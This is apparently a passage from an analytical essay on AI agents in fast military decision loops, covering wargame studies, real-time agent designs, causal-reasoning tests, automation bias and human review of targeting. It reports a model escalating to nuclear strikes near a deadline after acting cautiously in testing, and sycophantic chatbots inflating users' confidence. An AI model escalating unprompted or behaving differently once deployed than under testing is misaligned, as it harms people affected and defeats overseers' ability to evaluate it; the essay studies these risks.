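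The number of games is also small. If the deadline had made no difference and GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games against other models, all six would have been deadline games about 3 per cent of the time (28 of the 924 possible arrangements). That would be fairly strong evidence if GPT-5.2 were the only model tested, but it is weaker because GPT-5.2's result was the most striking of three. Claude's median escalation was near 850 both with and without a deadline. The study therefore shows that a deadline may change an agent's behaviour a great deal, but gives no reason to think that it usually does.

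Other researchers have commented more on the dangers than on the method. In Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, Tong Zhao of Princeton says that very short timelines could give military planners stronger reasons to rely on AI, and suggests that models may not understand stakes as people do. James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen worries that AI agents could intensify each other's responses. Jacobs presents the unintended escalations in 86 per cent of games as the models' own choices, but Payne's simulator produced these accidents at random. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame between two nuclear powers with AI players, and say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the source of such escalation is still unknown.

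The result matters most for testing. GPT-5.2's opponents had seen it hold back and predicted that it would keep doing so. Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of a 12-turn game when GPT-5.2 escalated and won. A military tester could make the same mistake by seeing an agent act cautiously in exercises without a deadline and approving it for a crisis that has one. Payne recommends testing models both with and without deadlines, which would take little extra effort.

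### Can a slow model help a fast one?

An agent can get both speed and careful reasoning by running two models at once, as Wen and colleagues do in AgileThinker. A slow model reasons continuously about a plan. Near the end of each step in the game, a fast model reads the latest state of the board and whatever the slow model has written so far, then chooses a move. The slow model doesn't need to finish, because an unfinished plan can still contain a useful warning.

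When the researchers cut the time per step from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, AgileThinker's score fell from 0.90 to 0.58, while the planner working alone fell from 0.92 to 0.05. On the hardest games, AgileThinker scored 0.50, compared with 0.15 for the fast model alone. However, it needs a second model running all the time, and it does very slightly worse than the planner alone when there is plenty of time. Designers also have to divide each step between the two models. The fast model needs enough time to answer, but giving it more time leaves it less of the slow model's reasoning to use.

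Zheng and colleagues tried a similar division of labour in their rescue simulator. A language model prepares a list of objects to save, and the robot works through it without querying the model again. Meanwhile, another model checks whether the current target still makes sense and proposes a new one if it doesn't. This design scored 0.44, compared with 0.25 for the best ordinary language model. Most of the gain came from the list, since the robot scored 0.40 with the list alone. The checking model had also received extra training, which may explain some of the advantage.

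The system calculates a staleness score from the time that has passed, the robot's own movement, changes in the objects and the spread of the fire or flood. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system discards its list and the model makes a new one. For the truck by the bridge, a plan only ten seconds old could expire as soon as the truck moves. This is better than a fixed expiry period, provided that a sensor detects the movement.

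Such designs act first and correct themselves afterwards. That is reasonable when a robot picks up a hairbrush instead of a handbag, because it can go back for the right item. In a military loop, the fast model could safely steer a camera this way, but it shouldn't fire a weapon before the slow model has finished.

The slow model can also work before the game begins. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study games that Jev had lost, try other moves in paused copies of those games, and write short instructions for Jev. One instruction for Mario was to release the jump button before jumping again. Jev then practised with the draft instructions at full speed, and GPT-6.1-sol revised them. The researchers adopted new instructions only if they raised Jev's score on a separate set of tasks.

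After two rounds, Jev's average score on tasks held back for the final test had risen from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six types of game. The teaching cost about 24 dollars in fees, and Jev played without further help from GPT-6.1-sol. The instructions also helped three other models, raising StartLux 4B's score from 12.22 to 25.05. StartLux 27B improved on average but got worse at Tetris and Temple, an obstacle-dodging game.

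When the teacher, GPT-6.1-sol, only read about Jev's failures and wrote advice, Jev scored 13.08, slightly less than with no advice. Practice by either the teacher or Jev alone made little difference, but one round of practice by both raised the score to 19.35. Some second-round instructions lowered scores. In Temple, they reduced the selection-task score from 47.04 to 26.29, and the researchers kept the earlier version.

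Armies already prepare decisions this way when they drill soldiers or write standing orders. A slow model could spend the night reviewing old drone footage and write a rule such as "ask for a second view before reporting a covered load as a weapon". The rule would be hard to test, because nobody can replay last week's patrol with a different decision to see what the truck would have done, whereas Pan and colleagues could return to a saved game and try another move. Their test tasks also came from the same types of game as the lessons, but an enemy may change tactics once its old ones stop working.

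### Can training against the clock replace these designs?

Language models usually learn to reason on tasks that don't change while they think, such as mathematics problems. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on real-time games. They made three changes to the usual method. The game kept running while the model practised, new observations appeared in its context while it reasoned, and the clock started slowly and sped up during training.

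In tests, the new model played Snake and Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road. On the kinds of task used in training, it earned on average 33 percentage points more of the available reward than the strongest model trained without a running clock. On tasks left out of training, the gap was 55 points. At the fastest speed, a model trained in the ordinary way lost at least 97 per cent of its reward, while the new model lost 18 per cent on familiar tasks and 31 per cent on unfamiliar ones.

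The three changes helped at different speeds. In Snake at the fastest speed, practising against a running clock raised the score on familiar tasks from 0.02 to 0.55. Adding new observations during reasoning raised it to 0.60, and the gradual speed-up raised it to 0.85. With four times as long between steps, the new observations raised the score from 0.56 to 0.94, and the gradual speed-up added nothing. The new observations probably helped more at the slower speed because the agent had time to read them.

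Training also seems to explain why cutting off reasoning hurt performance so much in the gym. Schneider and colleagues trained one version of their model to answer whenever its reasoning budget ran out. It did about as well as their best method at the slowest speed but fell behind at faster speeds. A strict time limit may therefore work if the model has been trained under one.

AgileThinker did much worse in these tests than in the original ones. On unfamiliar tasks it earned 18 per cent of the available reward on average, no more than the ordinary reasoning model. The comparison is a little unfair, since the game moved on after 50 to 400 tokens and AgileThinker was designed for thousands. Still, the result suggests that a slow component is of little use if the situation changes before it has written a few sentences.

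The evidence for the gains from training comes from one small model and two simple games. The method requires access to the model's parameters and a simulator that behaves like the real task, so a force that rents a closed model from a company may have to ask the company to do the training. If the simulator models the enemy incorrectly, the agent will learn to make the wrong decisions quickly.

### What do the games leave out?

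Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their models read accurate descriptions of the game and did not have to interpret pictures. A military agent has to wait for recognition software, which may give it the wrong label. The models also chose from a short list of legal moves, and the rules of each game stayed the same. The games had no decoys, such as a farm trailer made to look like a truck.

Most publicly known military systems require a person to approve an action, and that person may take longer than the model. RealtimeBench and the gym had no such step. The clock in a game is also fixed, whereas a commander planning to strike a building can often wait.

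Most importantly, losing a game has few consequences. In the gym's road-crossing game, an agent hit by a car goes back to the start and tries again. RealtimeBench scores the furthest point an agent reaches, so an agent that plays well and then crashes keeps its points. Under that scoring, an agent that tracked trucks correctly all morning and then mistook an ambulance for a rocket launcher would keep all the points it had earned before the mistake.

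## Why does weak causal reasoning matter more when time is short?

An AI agent's recommendation to act depends on an assumption about cause and effect. If the agent recommends moving a convoy to another road, the assumption is that the move will make the convoy safer. This assumption can be wrong even if the agent's records are accurate and its answer arrives on time. It is also harder to check than a fact. A photograph can show whether a truck is still under the trees, but not what the driver will do when a patrol approaches.

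Most evidence on how well models handle such claims comes from written tests that use civilian or invented material. One study compares models with military officers, but it also uses written scenarios.

### Three kinds of question about causes

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Imagine that enemy drones attack an airbase at night, and the base has a jammer that disrupts their radio links.

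The lowest level is association, or what tends to occur together. An officer who notices that the jammer is on might ask how many drones usually come on such nights, and old records can answer that. The second level is intervention, which means changing something rather than observing that it has changed. The officer now asks how many drones the enemy will launch if the crew switches the jammer on. The third level is the counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. After a jammed night with 11 drones, the officer might ask whether more would have come without the jamming.

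Pearl writes the first question as P(launches | jamming) and the second as P(launches | do(jamming)). The "do" means that someone turns the jammer on regardless of what usually determines when it is on. The two answers differ if the crew has reasons to jam on some nights and not on others. A visitor who sees the jammer running learns something about those reasons, and so about conditions that night, while the crew learns nothing about conditions by pressing the switch.

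*Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that counterfactual questions come up when people review a failure. One such question is whether the missiles would still have hit the school in Minab if the analyst's note had reached the target database. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) explains that these questions are difficult because nobody can observe the outcome that didn't happen.

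Choosing an action requires estimating the effect of an intervention. A commander deciding whether to jam wants to know how the night would differ with the jammer on rather than off. The commander can learn this from records of past nights only if the nights with jamming were otherwise similar to the nights without it.

### A jammer that does nothing

In this invented example, the jammer also disrupts the base's own drones, so the crew mostly uses it in bad weather, when those drones are on the ground anyway. The enemy's drones also fly badly in storms. The enemy launches 3 on any bad night and 11 on any clear one, whether or not the jammer is on. The log for 40 nights looks like this:

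| Weather | Jammed nights | Launches per jammed night | Other nights | Launches per other night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 18 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Clear | 2 | 11 | 18 | 11 |
| All | 20 | 3.8 | 20 | 10.2 |

The rows above the bottom one show that jamming prevents no launches, but an agent that reads only the bottom row will conclude that it prevents more than six a night. Weather is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the supposed cause (jamming) and the supposed effect (the number of launches), so the two move together without one causing the other.

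Pearl's work gives a way to correct for a confounder that somebody has recorded. Take the average for each kind of weather separately, then weight it by how common that weather is:

average launches under do(jamming) = Σ (average launches with jamming in weather *w*) × P(*w*)

Half of the 40 nights had bad weather, so jamming every night would give an average of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 11 = 7 launches a night. The same calculation for never jamming also gives 7. Sorting the nights by weather works here because weather is the only confounder. It would not be enough if the crew had also jammed more often when the enemy was short of drones.

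Suppose the next night is clear and the base has 11 interceptors, each of which can stop one drone. The agent switches on the jammer, expects about four drones, keeps four interceptors and sends the other seven to another base. Eleven drones arrive and at least seven get through. The harm came from sending interceptors away because the agent expected the jammer to work, not from switching it on. If the agent had left the jammer off, it would have expected about ten drones and kept enough interceptors for nearly all of them.

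### How does time come into it?

White's worry about systems that forecast what will happen without understanding why is part of a longer argument. Set out in full, it has five steps:

1. Models are weak at questions about intervention, so agents often choose actions on the basis of association.
2. People normally find causal errors by waiting, by looking for an observation that separates two explanations, by trying a small action first, or by asking a colleague for a rival explanation.
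3. A fast loop leaves no time for any of these.
4. Once the agent acts, its actions change the data, which hides the error.
5. An opponent who knows which pattern the agent relies on can stage it.

If all five claims are true, a causal error that a slow staff would have caught becomes a persistent weakness in a fast one. Some of the claims are better supported than others.

### Are current models weak at causal questions?

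Early tests suggested that language models were weak at causal reasoning. In Corr2Cause, models had to judge whether a causal claim followed from a set of correlations, and they did little better than guessing, according to *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025). CLadder, from 2023, gave models all the probabilities they needed. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, note that such questions mainly test whether a model can apply statistical rules. The jammer table is a problem of that kind, and a current model would probably solve it if given all the rows.

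Newer models do much better on at least some questions about real interventions. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, the independent researcher Yanjie He (2026) asked four models about 40 policies whose effects economists had already measured. Over all the questions and five styles of prompt, GPT-4.1 was right 67.6 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 74.7 per cent and GPT-5.2 96.3 per cent. One of the hardest questions was about a daycare centre that began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness increased because parents treated the fine as a price, and the four models together answered correctly in only 39 per cent of attempts.

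These were well-known studies, so the models' training data probably covered many of them. Yanjie He found that accuracy was unrelated to how often a study had been cited, which is some evidence against simple recall, but 40 cases are too few to settle it. An agent at the airbase would face a question with no published answer.

Accuracy fell from 80.8 per cent to 57.1 per cent when the prompt mentioned an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect. This result is more worrying for a headquarters, because a shift report containing the line "jamming works" could influence an agent in the same way. But GPT-5.2 must have resisted better than the other models. It averaged 96.3 per cent over all five prompts, so its accuracy under the false consensus was at least 81 per cent, even if all its errors occurred there.

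Open questions are harder to answer and to mark. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests six models on 220 of them, such as "what if smartphones had never caught on?" A separate model, GPT-5.4, broke each answer into causal links, checked whether the text supported each one, and marked the answer against a list of requirements, such as keeping to the premise. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. For every model, the share of links that held up was 8 to 16 percentage points lower on questions about history and society than on questions about science and technology. War raises both kinds of question, but how the enemy will react belongs with history and society.

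The scores are a weaker measure of truth than they seem, because a causal link counts as valid if the answer clearly states and supports it, even if it is false. The judge also comes from the same company as the top-scoring model.

A third test, CounterBench, is poor evidence of whether a model reasons well or badly about causes. It consists of formal counterfactual questions with two possible answers, so guessing gives 50 per cent. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1 per cent with medium reasoning, hardly more than the 48.6 per cent of GPT-3.5, which is several generations older. But a random forest, a simple statistical classifier that does no causal reasoning, scored 79.1 per cent after training on such questions. The program that generated the questions therefore probably left patterns in them that give away many of the answers.

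Rankings also change from test to test. GPT-5.5 ranked first on the what-if questions but eleventh in two rankings in *CausalDS* (2026), a test for agents that analyse data. GPT-6 Astra came first in one of those rankings and fourth in the other.

The first step of the argument is therefore out of date if it means that models can't answer questions about interventions. It is more plausible if it means that models struggle with them under particular conditions, such as when a consensus is misleading or an effect runs against common sense.

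### Ten battles and six officers

The closest military evidence supports the optimists, with large reservations. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making*, Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis (2026) gave ten battle scenarios to three models from early 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1) and to six officers. The officers ranged from new second lieutenants to colonels with more than 32 years of service. The researchers removed names, dates and places to keep the models from remembering what had happened. When asked to identify the battles, the models got none right.

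Each participant assessed both sides, proposed opening moves, adapted the plan to a surprise such as a supply failure, and explained the outcome. Two annotators checked each answer against a list of 30 facts about the battle. The F1 score combines the share of a participant's statements that were correct with the share of the listed facts that the participant mentioned. The best captain scored 0.893, Claude 0.874, o3 0.865 and DeepSeek R1 0.806. Second lieutenants averaged 0.848.

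Doumanas and colleagues also judged the quality of the reasoning. They rated Claude highest at tracing knock-on effects, for example from a rule of engagement to press coverage and then to political escalation. The officers were better at handling terrain and at making plans that troops could carry out. They conclude that models can show "genuine causal reasoning" when a structured series of prompts guides them.

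The scores don't establish that. The scenarios come from a company that sells miniature models for wargames, and some of the "historical" battles never took place, including one between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in northern Germany in 1977. The answer key for such a battle can only reflect how somebody designed the game. All nine participants also picked the right winner in all ten battles, so the descriptions may have made the outcome fairly obvious. A list of facts mainly rewards a complete account of the battle. It can't show whether a different action would have changed the result, because nobody reran the battle with that action.

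A smaller problem is how the researchers chose which answers to score. They ran each model five times per scenario and scored only the fifth run. The paper says in one place that they had fixed this rule in advance, and in another that the fifth run was the most complete and coherent. Every run started afresh, so there was no reason to expect the fifth to be better than the first.

The timings may be more important than the scores. Claude took about 56 seconds per scenario, while the second lieutenants took about two hours and 40 minutes. A commander with five minutes could get a model's causal analysis or no written analysis. This suggests that a fast loop can include causal reasoning, though the researchers caution that their scenarios leave out the missing information and communication delays of real operations.

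### Which checks does a fast loop remove?

When time is short, the clearest loss is the chance to wait for more evidence. If the crew at the airbase waits for the next clear night with the jammer on, 11 drones will arrive and the error will be plain. An agent with a minute to decide about tonight's interceptors can't wait that long.

Looking for an observation that distinguishes between explanations can be much quicker. The log contains two clear nights with jamming and two nights of bad weather without it, and those four nights contradict the agent's theory. Software could find them in well under a second, but the agent would need to have the weather in its records and think to sort by it. More time would not add missing weather data.

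Some evidence suggests that models are less likely than people to think of such a factor. Dettki and colleagues told more than 20 models about two causes of a single effect and asked how likely each event was. Most of the models treated the stated causes as almost the only ones. The 48 students who answered the same questions left more room for causes that the text didn't mention. At the airbase, weather is such a cause. However, the prompts didn't specify whether to consider outside causes, so the models may have taken the exercise more literally than the students did.

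Trying a small action is, in principle, the most reliable check on a causal explanation. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) describes a case in which two causal explanations fit the same observations, and a single intervention, setting one variable to see whether another changes, distinguishes them. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026) gives models a limited number of interventions and compares them with a simple rule that pushes one variable well above its average and checks which of its neighbours shift. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) examines whether models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, can run useful experiments on their own.

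The crew could do the same by tossing a coin each evening to decide whether to jam. Because the toss doesn't depend on the weather or anything else, jammed and unjammed nights would soon be alike in every other respect. But launches vary for many reasons. If their nightly standard deviation is four, and jamming would be worthwhile if it prevented three launches a night, the crew would need about 28 jammed nights and 28 unjammed ones, or eight weeks in total, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect (2 × 2.8² × 4² / 3²). A slow human staff probably wouldn't wait that long either, so speed only partly explains why armies don't run such tests.

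People seem to experiment less when they are in a hurry. In *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, 99 volunteers made repeated choices for a few dollars. Under time pressure they repeated earlier choices more often, and uncertainty influenced them less. The stakes were small, but a staff that keeps the jammer on because it was on yesterday would be doing something similar.

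### Can an agent supply its own rival explanation?

Asking for a rival explanation is the one check that AI may have made faster. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, Christopher Denzel (2026), a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, describes how his team used language models, including Claude inside Maven, to plan a campaign. He says that operational art (the design of campaigns) depends on causal reasoning under uncertainty, because nobody can prove in advance that a plan will work. The models quickly produced several coherent accounts of what the command was for. Each account failed at a different point, and the planners learned most from finding those points. They eventually advised the commander to accept three separate roles rather than force them into one scheme.

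An agent at the airbase could likewise produce five explanations for the quiet nights in a few seconds, and "bad weather" would probably be among them. Denzel worries that staffs won't use the tools this way. When planning was laborious, people had to dwell on the difficult parts. Now the tools can produce a coherent plan almost at once, and it can seem good enough before anyone has decided what matters most. He concludes that faster tools should lead commanders to slow down. This is one planner's experience of work that takes months, so it is weak evidence about decisions that take seconds.

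Sookermany and Slensvik (2026), in *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a similar unease among practitioners, whose plans still lack coherence despite better tools and more data. An article in Military Strategy Magazine casts more doubt on the tools themselves. It reports that in an experiment with staff officers at the US Army War College, language models were unreliable at calculation, reasoning about geography and remembering things over long periods. Doumanas and colleagues are more hopeful, and suggest that a model could temporarily stand in for a commander who is killed or out of contact.

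This disagreement is partly about different tasks. Denzel mainly claims that no algorithm can decide which objective deserves priority, and a model that was excellent at predicting consequences wouldn't disprove that. But a model standing in for a commander would have to set priorities as well as predict consequences, and the ten battles didn't test priority-setting.

Asking the same model again also helps little. Yanjie He asked each model every question ten times and took the majority answer, but accuracy rose only from 79.6 to 80.5 per cent because the models mostly repeated their wrong answers. An agent that asks a copy of itself whether jamming works may therefore get agreement. If it asks instead for the best case that jamming does not work, the answer might mention the weather.

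A fast loop nearly always rules out waiting and usually rules out field trials, but it can still leave time for checking the records or asking for another explanation. Whether those two steps happen depends on the agent's design and on whether the staff will let the agent's answer delay the action.

### Does a deadline itself cause causal errors?

Weak causal reasoning matters more when time is short because haste leaves no time to check it. This would be true even if haste didn't make the reasoning itself worse, and an experiment on people suggests that the two effects are separate.

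Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, taught students how three things were causally related, then asked them to estimate probabilities within 6, 9 or 20 seconds. The three things formed a chain, a common cause with two effects, or two causes with a common effect. This study comes closest to varying time and causal difficulty together, although the structures were not arranged from easy to hard.

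The students' answers were off by an average of 12.6 percentage points when they had 20 seconds and 14.5 when they had six. Most of the difference seems to come from caution, since people in a hurry gave answers closer to 50 per cent. Two errors specific to causal reasoning did not get worse.

One of these errors occurs when an event has two possible causes. For example, if only jamming or a faulty radio could have cut a drone's signal, and the radio works, then jamming must be the cause. In the experiment, learning that one cause was absent should have raised the probability of the other by 28.6 percentage points, to certainty. The students raised it by less than half a point on average, and they did no better with 20 seconds than with six.

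The results warrant caution because Kolvoort and colleagues excluded 15 of the 41 participants for answering too inaccurately, as well as 20 of the 37 in a second experiment that gave similar results. Even so, the experiment suggests that a few more seconds of thought don't correct a causal error. The students may have needed more evidence, which they had no way to gather in those seconds.

Most of the models that Dettki and colleagues tested handled the two-cause problem better than students did. Irrelevant text made many of them worse at it, but reasoning step by step largely restored their performance. In Yanjie He's study, models judged whether a policy raised, lowered or didn't change something. They were right 72 per cent of the time when asked plainly and 93 per cent when told to reason step by step first. The gain was smaller when the true effect was surprising, from 70 to about 84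 per cent. A tight deadline that cuts reasoning short could therefore make a model's causal judgements less accurate. Neither study timed the models, so neither shows how many seconds the improvement takes.

### What happens once the agent has acted?

The agent's own actions change the log it will read next time, as with the false report of a destroyed mortar. Suppose the agent at the airbase jams on each of the next 20 nights, ten bad and ten clear. The jamming prevents no launches, and the enemy launches 140 drones, an average of 7 a night. The log now has 40 jammed nights with an average of 5.4 launches, and the same 20 unjammed nights with an average of 10.2, so jamming still appears to prevent almost half of all launches.

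The new nights also contain the evidence that would correct the error. There are now 12 clear nights with jamming, and the enemy launched 11 drones on each of them, so anyone who sorts the log by weather will find the mistake more easily than before. An agent's actions may therefore expose a causal error instead of hiding it, provided that somebody recorded the relevant conditions and looks beyond the overall average. But if the agent jams every night for a year, the only unjammed nights in the log will be a year old, and the enemy may have changed its habits since then.

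An enemy that knows the base sends interceptors away when the jammer is on could make the problem much worse. For a month, it could launch only three drones on every jammed night, whatever the weather. The log would then show 3 launches on clear nights with jamming and 11 on clear nights without it, so sorting by weather would no longer reveal anything wrong. Even the coin toss would show that jamming reduces launches, which would be true that month because the enemy is choosing to launch fewer drones when the jammer is on. The enemy could then launch 40 drones on a clear night when the jammer is on and the base has only four interceptors left.

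To prevent this, people at the base would need to ask why jamming should work and whether the enemy has a reason to pretend that it does. Better causal reasoning about the log would not prevent it. Examining a crashed drone could help, because if it navigates without a radio link, the jammer can't have been stopping it.

This kind of deception can also fool people who have plenty of time. In 1973, Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal, and Israeli intelligence largely mistook the build-up in early October for another one until Egyptian forces crossed the canal on 6 October. Experienced analysts had months to consider the pattern and still trusted it. A fast loop leaves less time for doubt. AI agents add a new danger if many bases use the same model, because an enemy that learns how to mislead one agent may be able to mislead them all.

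### Don't experienced people match patterns too?

People also act on patterns when time is short, often successfully. The psychologist Gary Klein found that fire commanders rarely compare options. They recognise a situation as a familiar type, think of an action that usually suits it, imagine how that action would play out, and go ahead unless they foresee a problem. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. Since it often works for them, acting on a pattern can't be a fault in itself.

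In one of Klein's best-known cases, a lieutenant led his crew into a house to put out what looked like a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was too hot and too quiet for a fire of that size. He ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. He didn't know about the basement, but he noticed that the signs didn't fit a kitchen fire and treated that as a reason to leave.

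An agent could do something similar by comparing what happened with what it had predicted. It expects four drones at the airbase, so a fifth should make it call the interceptors back. That check requires no causal theory and takes almost no time. But it would come too late if the interceptors need an hour to return. Agents also often ignore evidence that they made a mistake earlier, as Wang, Wen and colleagues found in failed runs of civilian agents.

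Fire commanders also have advantages that military agents lack. They learn partly from interventions, because they act on fires and soon see the results, whereas a language model has learned mostly from text about what other people did. Military agents also face enemies who can study them and adapt, which a fire can't do. Pattern matching is most reliable when the signs are stable and feedback is quick. Those conditions may hold when a ship is defending itself against a familiar type of missile, but not when an enemy is planning a surprise.

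Simple rules can also help when time is short, and they can do better than analysis. A program with fixed rules beat most of the language models in the rescue simulator once the clock was running. The airbase could adopt the rule "on a clear night, keep all 11 interceptors, whatever the jammer is doing", which would work whether or not jamming has any effect. If jamming did work, seven interceptors would sit idle on some nights, but that is a small loss compared with seven drones getting through.

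Somebody still has to choose the rule. "On a jammed night, keep four interceptors" is as simple and fast as the rule based on the weather, but jamming doesn't affect the number of drones, while the weather does. The staff can work that out during the day, with the full log and a colleague who disagrees, so that the agent doesn't have to at night.

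## Can people or added checks catch an error in time?

Rules chosen in advance won't prevent every error, so a person or an added check has to catch the rest before an AI agent's proposal becomes an action. In most publicly known military systems, a person does this. That reviewer needs the authority to refuse, information that doesn't come from the agent, and time to look at the evidence.

Suppose the agent near the bridge requests a strike on the pickup truck, and a major has to approve it. If she has ten seconds, she can read the request but can't watch the drone footage. If she has ten minutes but only the agent's summary, she can check whether the summary is plausible, but a false summary may be plausible too. If she does watch the footage and sees no mortar, she may still approve the strike because her commander treats every refusal as an obstacle.

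Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 also warned that reviewers may lack the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An approval button alone therefore doesn't prove that a person is in control.

No one seems to have publicly measured how often military reviewers catch an AI system's errors. The evidence comes from experiments with civilian participants, accidents with older air defences, and people who describe or defend their own side's work.

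### How much time does each target get?

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. A single team reviewing 1,000 targets one after another in that time would have about 86 seconds for each. Fifty teams working in parallel would have 72 minutes for each, which is enough to find a recent satellite picture and telephone the analyst who wrote the entry. But keeping fifty teams on duty around the clock would take 150 teams working eight-hour shifts, and the public doesn't know how many Central Command had.

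Staff may also have prepared many of the targets long before the first day. A naval base doesn't move, so a lawyer could have reviewed it months earlier. The 86 seconds would then be weak evidence of how carefully anyone looked. More time doesn't guarantee a better review, though. The school in Minab had been on file for years, and several reviews left its entry unchanged.

Prepared target lists also run out. In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, a former senior military official says that about two weeks into a conflict, a force is near the end of its list and commanders start to demand new targets. Reviewers could therefore face the most pressure in the third week, even if strikes have decreased by then.

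Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, quotes retired General Michael Kurilla, who ran Central Command until 2025, as saying he had built a system that could "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours". American forces usually call targeting "dynamic" when a target turns up too late for the planned list. If Kurilla meant that, nobody could have reviewed those targets months ahead, and reviewers would have only that day to check them. But he was describing what his own system could do, and may have used the word loosely.

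The Iran campaign averaged fewer targets, about 340 a day. At that rate, one team would have a little over four minutes for each target, while fifty teams splitting the targets would have about three and a half hours for each. The number of reviewers therefore matters at least as much as the speed of the software.

### Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. After answering, they could receive advice from a human analyst or an AI system and change their answer.

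People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this levelled off among those who knew most. A short course could therefore make an operator worse at reviewing, by replacing distrust with too much trust. However, the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and the advice was a simple identification, without the page of fluent reasons a language model can add.

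*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School, tested 1,372 people on puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

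In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with access to a chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without one when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. The same pattern, which Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender", appeared in a second experiment with a time limit and a third with payments and feedback. Nobody told the participants which answers were false, so the experiments can't show what Defense One reports, that users follow the AI even when they know it is wrong.

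If a chatbot with these effects were right nine times in ten, it would raise the staff's average accuracy by 21 points (0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 15). But a reviewer matters only when the chatbot is wrong, and in those cases the staff would be less accurate than people who had never seen its answer. A headquarters that measured only average accuracy would see the overall improvement and miss this drop.

A reviewer who asks the chatbot to double-check may not get much help either. If the major asks the agent whether the load could be a mortar, she may get several reasons why it could. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton asked 557 people to find the rule behind a series of numbers while talking to a chatbot. An ordinary chatbot made people more confident without helping them find the rule. People who received examples chosen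 without regard to their current guess found it five times as often.

The participants were civilians solving puzzles. Officers who are accountable for a strike have stronger reasons to check, but in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, paying people for correct answers did not remove the effect.

### The Patriot and the *Vincennes*

Armed forces faced this problem long before language models. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. On 2 April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

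Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, writes in *The Triage Trap* that the crews trusted the automated classification over human observations that contradicted it. This is only partly fair to the crew that hit the Tornado. They had about one minute to decide, and the only check they could make in that time was for the radio signal that identifies friendly aircraft. They got no reply, which seemed to confirm the wrong classification.

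On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members mistakenly reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. The captain had less than four minutes to decide, while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats.

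In *AI on the Frontline* (2025), the political scientist Kreps writes that investigators concluded the system had performed as designed and operators had misread ambiguous signals under stress. She links the failure to poor preparation for difficult conditions. The altitude, however, was not ambiguous, and anyone who had read the figure twice, a few seconds apart, would have seen it rising.

Telling crews to trust the machine less might have saved the Tornado, but it would have been bad advice on the *Vincennes*. A better rule for ships and missile batteries is to check the claim that would justify firing against a separate measurement. On the *Vincennes*, software could have compared the reported descent with the recorded altitude in well under a second. Both weapon systems followed fixed rules and neither was an AI agent, so these cases are better evidence about hurried crews than about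 current software.

### How long did Israeli officers look at Lavender's targets?

The shortest review times in public reporting come from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* published Yuval Abraham's interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated how likely each person in Gaza was to belong to an armed group. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a bombing, mainly to make sure the person was a man. The officers also said an internal check of a sample had found the system wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

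The Israeli army denied this account. It said it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently examine each target to make sure it is lawful.

The public can't settle this dispute. The anonymous officers described their own experience, which may not have been typical, and the army described its rules, which busy staff may not have followed. Talbert calls the reporting politically contested and says his argument does not depend on it.

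If the officer's account is accurate, the 20 seconds spent on each check were only part of the problem. Checking that a target is a man can expose an error only when the person is a woman or a child. It would miss almost every case in which the system had mistaken a civilian man for a fighter, even if the check took an hour.

### When is a check worth the delay?

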